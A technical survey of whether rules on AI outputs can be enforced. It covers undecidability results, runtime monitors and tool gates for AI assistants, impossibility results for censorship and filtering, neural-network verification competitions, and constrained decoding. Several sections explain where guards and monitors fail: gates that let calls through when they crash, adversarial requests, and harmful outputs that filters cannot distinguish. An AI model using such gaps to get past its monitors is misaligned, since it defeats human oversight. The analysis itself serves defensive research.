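The pipe's range constraint is decidable as long as a program can compute its limits, even if they change with the pipe's state. Lists of banned phrasings are also decidable. So is the rule that brackets must nest correctly, although no finite automaton can check it at unlimited depth.

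The rule that a model must never output a false statement of arithmetic is undecidable. These statements are about whole numbers and may use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". A guard can check "17 × 23 = 391" by calculation, but it cannot confirm a claim about every number by trying each one. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements and no false ones. An exact guard would make such a list possible, because an algorithm could run through all statements and keep those the guard passes.

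Amer and colleagues add that truth becomes decidable if the statements use addition but not multiplication. Restricting the language that a model may use can therefore make a rule about truth enforceable.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose the pipe's model writes short control programs instead of single settings, and the rule forbids any program that would ever set the pressure above 20 bar. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that fits the pipe with a small change:

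1. Start with n = 4.
2. If n is not the sum of two prime numbers, set the pressure to 23 bar.
3. Add 2 to n and return to step 2.

The program breaks the rule only if some even number from 4 upwards is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, with no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Running the program for a year without a violation would not show that it is safe, and proving it safe from its code would prove the conjecture.

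A single hard program doesn't make the rule undecidable, because a guard could have the right verdict for that program stored. The general argument replaces the search with an arbitrary program P: "Run P without access to the valve, and if P stops, set the pressure to 23 bar." This breaks the rule exactly when P stops, so an exact guard could determine, for every P, whether P stops.

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would therefore be wrong about D whichever answer it gave.

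Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property from the text of an arbitrary program. The original theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions that programs perform, since a program could set the pressure to 23 bar and then run forever without returning anything. Their version doesn't require a full generator, only one that can write every program of the form "Run P, and if P stops, set the pressure to 23 bar".

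When a rule limits a program's output, violations are easier to confirm than compliance, since an engineer can run the program and wait for it to exceed the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that for the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm all the violations, and none can confirm all the compliant programs. Adding rules to a checker doesn't let it certify every safe program either. For any sound checker of n bits, there is a safe program of roughly n bits that it never certifies.

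If programs must stop within a fixed number of steps, the rule becomes decidable, because the guard can run each program for that long in isolation. Pérez-Acle shows that, on standard models of a computer, a checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, even if it reads their text instead of running them. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study AI agents with limits on context, numerical values and running time. They find that deciding whether such an agent will run a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP, so this problem is at least as hard as verifying a network.

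Both results concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle found in simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the difficulty came from programs built to defeat the checker and was not typical. A guard can also enforce a stricter rule that is decidable. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider give the example of enforcing "the program eventually stops" by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. This is sound, but it also rejects every program that stops after more than 100 steps.

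Amer and colleagues prove that harmful messages form an undecidable set if the reader carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and without limits of time or memory. No plant operator can do this, and Amer and colleagues write that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion". It leaves open whether an exact guard for notes to the operator could exist.

### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

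A monitor receives each action just before the program performs it and can stop the program. For the Goldbach program, the monitor compares every pressure command with the limit of 20 bar. If the program issues the command for 23 bar, the monitor stops the program; otherwise the search continues. The monitor enforces the limit exactly, without anyone needing to know whether the conjecture is true.

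Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. No analysis of a program's text can decide for every program whether it follows this rule, but a monitor only has to wait until a program is about to write to one of those cells.

In the model of Amer and colleagues, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether the sequence of actions so far breaks the rule. If the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm simply compares the actions with the list. The result holds only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time.

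Rules can also depend on earlier actions. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone later. "Every user eventually gets access" is not a safety property, because a user who is still waiting may yet get access, but it becomes one if the rule sets a maximum waiting time. These monitors also cannot enforce rules on information flow, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have output if the secret had been different.

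*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to an AI assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A gate in front of the assistant's tools can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a rule to send nothing after the user revokes access. For the first, the gate must keep a running total, and for the second, it must record whether access has been revoked. A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check the list exactly, but it relies on a fallible judge to recognise personal data, so any guarantee for this rule depends on that judge.

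A gate of this type cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It cannot undo a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a sequence that would have complied.

An implementation can fail to provide a guarantee that is possible in theory. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that check each tool call's name and arguments, and the current database state, before the call runs. If a gate crashes, the software logs the error and lets the call through. This avoids new false alarms from faulty gates, but a gate that crashes on a forbidden call is no longer sound.

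Monitors have the same recovery problem as the pipe's range check. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect a violation only after much of the program has run, so the plant may need a way to reverse earlier valve movements.

A monitor also does not help when the harmful action is to deliver a text. Whether the command "show this note to the operator" is harmful depends on the note, so the monitor has to judge the note. Amer and colleagues prove that if the forbidden texts form an undecidable set, no monitor can enforce a rule against them exactly. A rule on a later action may still work. For example, if the hand valve has an electronic lock, a monitor can keep the valve locked at high pressure, whatever instructions the note contains.

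*The Two Boundaries* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem, that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will violate a policy unless the programs are restricted. This doesn't follow when the policy is a list of forbidden actions, because the monitor can check the action itself, and Rice's theorem only rules out predicting what a program will do from its text.

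### Outputs of limited length

Real language models stop at some maximum length, so they aren't full generators and the guard theorem does not apply to them directly. A length limit leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so a table of the forbidden ones is an exact guard. Such a table exists for every policy, including undecidable ones.

Such a table may be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ outputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. If the policy is undecidable, it is also true that no single algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any string w is forbidden, by producing the table for the length of w and looking up w.

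The theorem rules out a general method for constructing exact guards, but it leaves open whether one can be built for a given product. An exact guard for a particular bounded model may be easy to find and may not need a lot of computation, since the policy may fit in a few lines of code within the model's bound.

Whether a model can produce every string up to its limit is a separate question. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses post-training that preserves "support", meaning that every output that was possible before remains possible, though perhaps much rarer. An engineer can't assume that such training has removed the forbidden strings. Amer and colleagues nevertheless insist that anyone who relies on a claim about which strings a model can produce must justify it.

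### How often a guard must err

The infinitely many errors in the guard theorem may all fall on strings that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any probability distribution over outputs, some sound guard has a false-alarm rate as low as one likes:

1. Choose a tolerance δ, say 0.001.
2. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so some finite set U of strings has a total probability above 0.999.
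3. Let the guard pass the permitted strings in U and block every other string.

The guard is sound because it passes only permitted strings. It raises a false alarm only when a permitted output lies outside U, which has a probability below 0.001. The theorem therefore sets no lower bound on average error, and only measurement can show how often a real filter errs.

The argument proves that such a guard exists but does not show how to build it. Building it requires knowing which strings in U are permitted. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can determine this for every finite set, because running it on sets of one string would decide the policy. The low false-alarm rate also holds only for the chosen distribution. If the pipe's model starts writing about a new pump, its notes may all fall outside U, and the guard would then block every one.

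People who seek forbidden outputs also change the distribution. Suppose an adversary makes a fraction α of all requests, and each of those requests has probability σ of producing a forbidden output that the guard passes. If each such output causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per request, over all requests, is at least ασλ, however low the average error in ordinary use. If α is 1 in 1,000, σ is 1 in 100 and λ is £1 million, the expected loss is at least £10 per request. A sound guard makes σ zero, which is a reason to prefer one where forbidden outputs would cause large losses and false alarms are tolerable.

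### When the rule depends on the reader

*LLM Censorship* (2023) studies rules on what a text conveys. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to models that output programs, but acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They therefore prove a second result for outputs of limited length.

This result assumes that the model can carry out any instructions for transforming its output, and that the rule forbids any text from which its recipient could recover forbidden content. The guard has access to the text but not to the recipient's background knowledge. Any permitted text might convey something forbidden to a recipient with the right knowledge, so the rule would have to forbid that text as well. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the only consistent rules are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

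Amer and colleagues explain that this result does not contradict their finding that outputs of limited length always admit an exact guard, because the two results concern different policies. Their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas the policy in *LLM Censorship* depends on the recipient. Much of the impossibility comes from defining the policy that way. The proof does not apply to a narrower rule, such as a plant's ban on notes that are dangerous on a plain reading.

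The first assumption may also fail, because models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models with tools such as code interpreters may come closer to meeting the assumption. One remedy they discuss is to restrict outputs to a set that people have approved in advance, which makes the model less useful. That might be acceptable for the pipe, because a few dozen approved sentences could cover most of what an operator needs to read.

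### The computing cost of filtering

An exact guard may exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with limited computing time. Its results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a long, predetermined amount of step-by-step computation to solve, and cryptographers have proposed several candidates.

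They prove that for any language model M, there is another model M′, about as fast as M, and a measure of harm such that the outputs of M′ are harmful but no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. An efficient filter is one whose running time grows at most polynomially, and it may run for longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure of harm, which represents an output's eventual effects in the world and may take far longer to compute than either can run. They also prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

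The theorem concerns outputs such as a long business plan whose harmful effects would emerge only when someone carried it out. It doesn't affect the pipe's range check because, as Ball and colleagues point out, an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to determine.

They also concede that the models in their proofs may behave in a contrived way. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), defends the approach by arguing that a filter imposed from outside, without access to a model's internals, has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it is weaker for a company that filters one known model, because the theorem does not show that this model resembles M′.

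The same version concludes that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. This goes well beyond the theorems, which show that filters using little computation fail for some models but do not establish how much filtering a given model needs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic overall, but it similarly cautions that computational limits on verifying alignment (whether an AI system acts as people intend) are worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

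## Competitions and trials of verification tools

The hardness results so far concern worst cases, so they don't show how well verifiers do on the networks that engineers build. The best evidence on this comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. In 2025 its organisers tested seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 they tested 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks.

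### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Every tool receives the network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and the property in VNN-LIB. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours.

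A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores 0 for a timeout. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has a better than 93.75% chance of being right.

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. If the counterexample does violate the property, the tool that answered "holds" loses 150 points. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false "holds" earns 10 points, the same as a true one.

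### The 2026 results

The main track had 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the four tools that settled the most, and for a simple baseline:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Total settled | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
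| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came close behind with 92%, although an AI wrote it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple only runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds without any splitting, yet it settled 46%. Nearly half of the main track is therefore fairly easy.

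The "incorrect" column mixes errors of different seriousness, because it includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its author reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, but the totals don't show how many were false proofs.

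The column can also omit false proofs. On a benchmark of 200 vision transformer instances, the tool ACT reported that the property held in every instance, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's developers had mostly excluded images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT received full marks. It may be better at this kind of network, but it had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and the competition had no way to check the 77 extra claims.

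Two benchmarks were designed to catch such errors. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 100 3-SAT formulas with known answers, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on this benchmark. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. NeuralSAT's other eight errors and α,β-CROWN's only error occurred on SoundnessBench.

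### Benchmarks about output limits

TLL Verify Bench is the closest to a plain range constraint. Its networks have two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and one output. The property is that the output stays above a given number, or below it, so a full range would take two such proofs. Other benchmarks also include limits on outputs:

| Benchmark | Property | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Tools that settled all |
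|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | output above or below a number | 32 | 32 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | limits and rankings of advice scores | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | output between limits that depend on the input | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| NN4Sys | bounded prediction error, and order between outputs | 194 | 194 | 1 |
| ml4acopf | power-grid predictions within physical limits | 69 | 68 | 0 |

For ACAS Xu, the three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The instances include the limit on the "clear of conflict" score for all 45 networks, which Reluplex had proved for 41 in about 110 hours. The first 45 instances in the published results appear to be this property, and PyRAT proved each in less than three seconds. Newer hardware accounts for some of the speed-up.

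SobolBox, one of the five tools with a perfect score on TLL Verify Bench, doesn't prove anything. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "holds" if the outputs it found obey the rule. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". All 20 of its "holds" answers on this benchmark agreed with those of the real verifiers, which is less surprising because the networks have only two inputs. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox had two incorrect results and received credit for nine "holds" answers, although α,β-CROWN could prove only eight properties.

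### Where tools run out of time

Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For 10,000 test images per network, the tool checked whether any small change to the pixels could alter the predicted label. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, a total of almost 35 days of computing.

The share of timeouts was 14.3% for a wide network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, and 6.6% for a narrower one. It was only 1.3% for two networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, but they classified about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the first two. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a network that classifies images accurately and one that is easy to verify.

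The tool ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons are unstable, without changing its outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of the resulting instances, while PyRAT settled 94.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Two correct programs can produce different outputs from the same network if they add numbers in a different order. Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the result is 0. A program that adds the two large numbers first gets 1, which is the exact sum.

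Rounding affects both the verifier and the network. A verifier that rounds its own bounds may report a range slightly narrower than the true one, unless it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Even a correct proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because the network rounds at every step. If the pipe model's proven range is 1.3 to 18.9 bar, rounding would have to shift the output by more than 1 bar to break the limits, which is unlikely unless the network contains very large numbers. A proven maximum of 19.99999 bar would leave almost no margin for rounding error.

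Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. For the pipe, an input with a flow of 50.00001 litres a second could have counted, although the rule only covers flows up to 50. One tool could then correctly prove the rule while another received credit for finding a violation.

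The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and compare the output with the limits:

- If the output clearly breaks the rule, the counterexample counts, and tools that answered "holds" lose points.
- If the output falls short of breaking it by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

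The fixed program also rounds, so Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline verdict may depend on how the program carries out its arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a "holds" answer gives them nothing they can check as easily. Several research groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are working on verifiers that also output a proof. For the two-neuron network and the rule y < 1.5, the proof could record the contradiction in each of the two cases from the Reluplex example, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. A small separate program could check both contradictions using exact fractions and confirm that the two cases cover every x, so users would not have to trust the large program that found the proof.

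In practice, proofs can be very long, since they may need a contradiction for every branch of the search. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. A checked proof about exact arithmetic would still not account for how the deployed network's arithmetic differs.

Developers can also prove a verifier's components sound once, in advance. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) addresses how to generate such components automatically. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values lie within the bounds it has computed. This test is less demanding than a proof, but it can only reveal bugs, not rule them out.

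### Controllers in a feedback loop

VNN-COMP tests tools on networks in isolation, but a network used as a controller affects the state it receives as its next input. ARCH-COMP, a separate annual competition, covers these feedback systems. Tools compute a set containing every state the system could reach after one control step, feed that set back into the network, and repeat. Any overestimate in the set carries over to the next step and can grow.

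The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, although one tool became much faster. One benchmark requires a small drone to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a range of starting positions and speeds one hundredth as wide in each dimension.

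No tool has solved the full spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the speed limit is 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is the distance to the other craft. At the closest starting point, d is about 99 and the limit is 0.403. The highest starting speed is 0.396, so even a slightly loose bound can cross the limit. Simulations stayed stable, but CORA's computed set of possible states grew too large to prove anything. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed rule, the only one of its kind in the competition.

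Verdicts can also depend on how a tool models the control loop. For a single pendulum, three tools modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and they proved that the angle reaches its permitted range in time and stays there. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled a controller that reacts continuously, and found a starting state from which the pendulum misses the range. Both results can be correct, but a proof is useful only if its timing matches the real controller's.

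### The EASA and Collins Aerospace trial

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins wants to use machine learning in aircraft, and certification authorities expect strong evidence that a safety-critical component has no unintended behaviour.

Collins had also given VNN-COMP a benchmark from this field. Its three networks take a series of sensor measurements and estimate how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing, will last. Some of the properties are range constraints, which require the estimate to fall within an expected range when the measurements are within given limits. Others require the estimate to stay stable when some readings change by 5% to 40%, or to move in the right direction when they shift.

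By 2026, seven tools could settle all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. These networks have at most 262,000 parameters (the weights and biases set in training) and 800 inputs. The network in a second Collins benchmark has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools settled its six instances, but all six were violations, so the results don't show whether any tool could prove a property of that network.

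Getting a part approved also takes much more than solving a benchmark. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

### How large a transformer can be verified

A network's parameter count alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 in the vision transformer benchmark, whose networks have at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, so uncertainty in one value scales the uncertainty in another. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang,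 Wei and colleagues, 2026) obtained tighter bounds than earlier methods, especially for deeper networks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the next-token predictions of the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method covers tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input text and multiplies its error allowance by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at one size of change, but testing showed that some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the errors found in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the share of cases certified to 40%. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, these certificates are not mathematical proofs.

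Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed bounds one layer at a time for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They bounded how far each of the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers can differ from the original computation. They built each layer's input set from the values that altered sentences produced at that layer, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Memory is one obstacle to scaling, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) eases it by splitting the work across several graphics processors.

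All these results cover small regions around particular inputs. Verifying that a rule holds for every possible prompt is far harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying the model may have to try every input. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure that a tool can exploit, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

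### Who chooses the properties

Benchmark creators choose the properties to be verified in VNN-COMP, and the participating teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. Many creators also adjust the difficulty. The CIFAR-100 image benchmark leaves out cases that a basic method can prove, and the power-grid benchmark sets its limits so that a simple attack finds no violation. The 94% that α,β-CROWN settled is therefore a poor estimate of its chances on a new network.

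The competition doesn't test whether a property is worth proving. The ACAS Xu benchmark still includes the rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score, and a tool earns 10 points for each violation it finds, although Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that such violations were acceptable. A tool would also get full marks for proving a rule that was too lenient, for example if an engineer entered the pipe model with a limit of 20 bar and forgot that the pipe tolerates only 8 bar when the valve is shut.

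## Experiments that build the range into the output

When a verifier times out, an engineer who can change the model can add a final step that keeps every setting within the limits. If the model outputs numbers directly, this step is a formula. A language model writes numbers digit by digit, so the step is a rule about which digit may come next.

### Sigmoids, clipping and projection

The pipe's formula, 20/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), generalizes to any limits a and b as a + (b − a)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a scaled sigmoid. Another component can supply a and b, so the limits can change with the state of the pipe. The drawback is that the sigmoid flattens near its limits, and training adjusts a model according to how strongly its output responds to small changes. With a range of 0 to 20 bar, a small change in z moves the output about 25 times as much at 10 bar as at 19.8 bar, so a model that often has to command nearly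 20 bar learns slowly.

Clipping, max(a, min(b, z)), can reach the limits exactly, but its output is constant beyond them. If z is 23 during training and the right setting is 18, the output stays at the upper limit of 20 for any small change in z, so the model learns nothing from that example.

Projection extends clipping to several numbers by moving them to the nearest permitted combination. Suppose the settings of two pipes may differ by at most 4 bar, and the model produces 18 and 10. Both are within the permitted range of 0 to 20, so clipping each one changes nothing, while projection gives 16 and 12. This projection is easy to compute, but Francobaldi and Lombardi point out that when a classifier must never assign certain pairs of labels together, each projection is an NP-hard problem, which the system has to solve for every input.

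### SMLE

Francobaldi and Lombardi designed SMLE to guarantee that such rules hold without needing a projection each time the model runs. A large network of any design turns the input into a list of numbers. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and SMLE clips the numbers to these limits. A final linear layer turns the clipped list into the output.

The clipping happens one layer before the output, so it doesn't enforce the rule by itself, but it makes the rule easy to verify. The clipped list always lies inside a known box, whatever the large network computes, so a verifier only has to check whether any point in the box leads to a forbidden output. If the limits and the rule are linear, this check takes polynomial time, regardless of the network's size.

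Suppose the pipe model's list has two numbers, u and v, which SMLE clips to between 0 and 1, and the last layer computes 12u + 9v + 0. Training repairs the last layer by changing its three parameters as little as possible:

1. At u = v = 1 the output is 21 bar, which breaks the limit of 20. The smallest repair lowers each parameter by 1/3.
2. The constant is now −1/3, so u = v = 0 gives a negative pressure, which is a new counterexample.
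3. The smallest repair that fixes both counterexamples gives 11.5u + 8.5v, which runs from exactly 0 to exactly 20 over the box.

The box is an over-approximation. If the large network never produces u = 1 and v = 1 together, the original layer might never have reached 21 bar, in which case the repair made the model less accurate unnecessarily.

SMLE makes one such repair after every training step and a full series of repairs at the end. If the final series runs out of attempts, there is no guarantee, but it succeeded for every model in the experiments. Francobaldi and Lombardi used three groups of tasks: nine synthetic regression problems with randomly generated linear rules, 25 time series in which consecutive predictions could differ only by a set amount, and five labelling datasets with banned pairs of labels. They compared SMLE with two simpler methods. One corrects the training data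 to obey the rule and then trains an ordinary network. The other trains an ordinary network and projects each prediction.

| Method | Violations | Running time, relative to an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected training data | over 50% of synthetic test cases for the worst rules | 1 |
| Projection of each prediction | none | up to about 8,000 times on the labelling tasks |
| SMLE | none | about 2 times |

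SMLE was slightly less accurate than the other methods overall, though it came close in most cases and did better in some of the labelling tasks. On average it explained about 82% of the variance in the synthetic tasks and 95% to 96% in the time series. Part of any loss comes from the rule, because a random rule often contradicts the data, and then even perfect predictions score below 100% once they are corrected to obey it. The network trained on corrected data sometimes scored above this ceiling, which it could do only by breaking the rule.

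SMLE is unnecessary for keeping a single pressure between 0 and 20 bar, since a sigmoid or a clip gives the same guarantee with less computation. It is useful when a rule ties several outputs together and the model must respond quickly. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave floating-point rounding errors to future work, so the guarantee, like many verifiers' proofs, does not cover them.

### How constrained decoding works

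A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Constrained decoding adds a step called masking before each pick. Masking gives zero probability to every token that would make the required format impossible, and scales up the other probabilities so that they again sum to 1.

For whole numbers from 0 to 120, the format is the regular expression `[0-9]|[1-9][0-9]|1[01][0-9]|120`. Its four parts cover one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers, 100 to 119, and 120. Software converts the pattern into a table of what may come next:

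| Written so far | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|
| nothing | any digit |
| 0 | end of the number |
| 1 to 9 | any digit, or end |
| 10 or 11 | any digit, or end |
| 12 | 0, or end |
| 13 to 99 | end |
| 100 to 120 | end |

After "12", the mask therefore blocks the digits 1 to 9, the decimal point, the minus sign and every letter. Suppose the model was about to write 125, with a probability of 90% for "5", 6% for "0", 3% for ending the number and 1% for everything else. The mask leaves only "0" and ending the number, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100% gives a 67% chance of 120 and a 33% chance of 12.

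A mask on digits guarantees a number in the range, but that number can be far from the one the model would otherwise have written. For example, if the upper limit is 120 and the model is about to write 130, the mask allows "1" and then "3" but no third digit, so the output is 13. Clipping would have given 120.

The table assumes that each digit is a separate token. *LASER* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that this holds for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, but that LLaMA-3 merges digits into longer tokens. If "125" is a single token, the mask has to block it at the first step while still allowing "120".

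Developers rarely write such patterns by hand. They usually describe the output in JSON Schema, a standard for specifying the fields of a JSON object, whose `minimum` and `maximum` keywords set limits on numbers. A service can build these limits into the mask, or it can enforce only the field names and types and leave the limits to a later check. A service that accepts the schema without an error may be doing either. A developer can test this by setting a maximum of 120 and instructing the model to answer 130. If the model ever returns 130, the service isn't enforcing the limit during generation. Replies of 13 or 120 suggest a mask, although the model may also have read the schema and adjusted its answer. A range check on the parsed number shows whether each output is within the limits.

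### Effects on answer quality

Researchers disagree about whether masking makes a model's answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't if the prompt and the model's reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and the mask allows the correct answer. Masking then divides the probability of the correct answer by a number no greater than 1, so that probability rises or stays the same. In the example above, if the right answer is 120, its chance after "12" rises from 6% to 67%, but if it is 125, which the mask forbids, its chance falls to zero.

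They also ran experiments with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and separated two kinds of constraint. A format constraint only requires a JSON object with an answer field that can hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer itself:

- for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to a whole number from 0 to 9,999,999,999
- for the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, to a whole number from 0 to 999
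- for a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, to exactly four letters.

The largest gain came in the letter puzzle. When Llama3-8B reasoned freely before giving its answer in JSON, it scored 53.6% with or without the format constraint and 71.0% with the four-letter limit. Examples from the study show why. In one, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". The mask prevented it from stopping after three letters, so it added the missing "a", which fixed a copying error in an answer it had already reasoned out correctly.

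There is less evidence on numeric ranges. On GSM8K, the two constraints together raised Qwen3.5-9B from 90.4% to 93.9% in the same setting, but Nguyen and colleagues don't separate the effect of the range. They attribute the benefit of the validity constraint on numbers mainly to standard notation, such as 28 instead of 28.00. The limit on answers to these school problems was also almost 10 billion, so the result provides little evidence about a tight range like 0 to 20.

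Some of the largest differences in the study reflect strict scoring. When Gemma2-9B had to put its reasoning inside the JSON object as well, it scored 0% on GSM8K without constraints and 86.7% with them. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies exactly matched the required format, and the study counted the rest as wrong, including correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which much ordinary software would accept.

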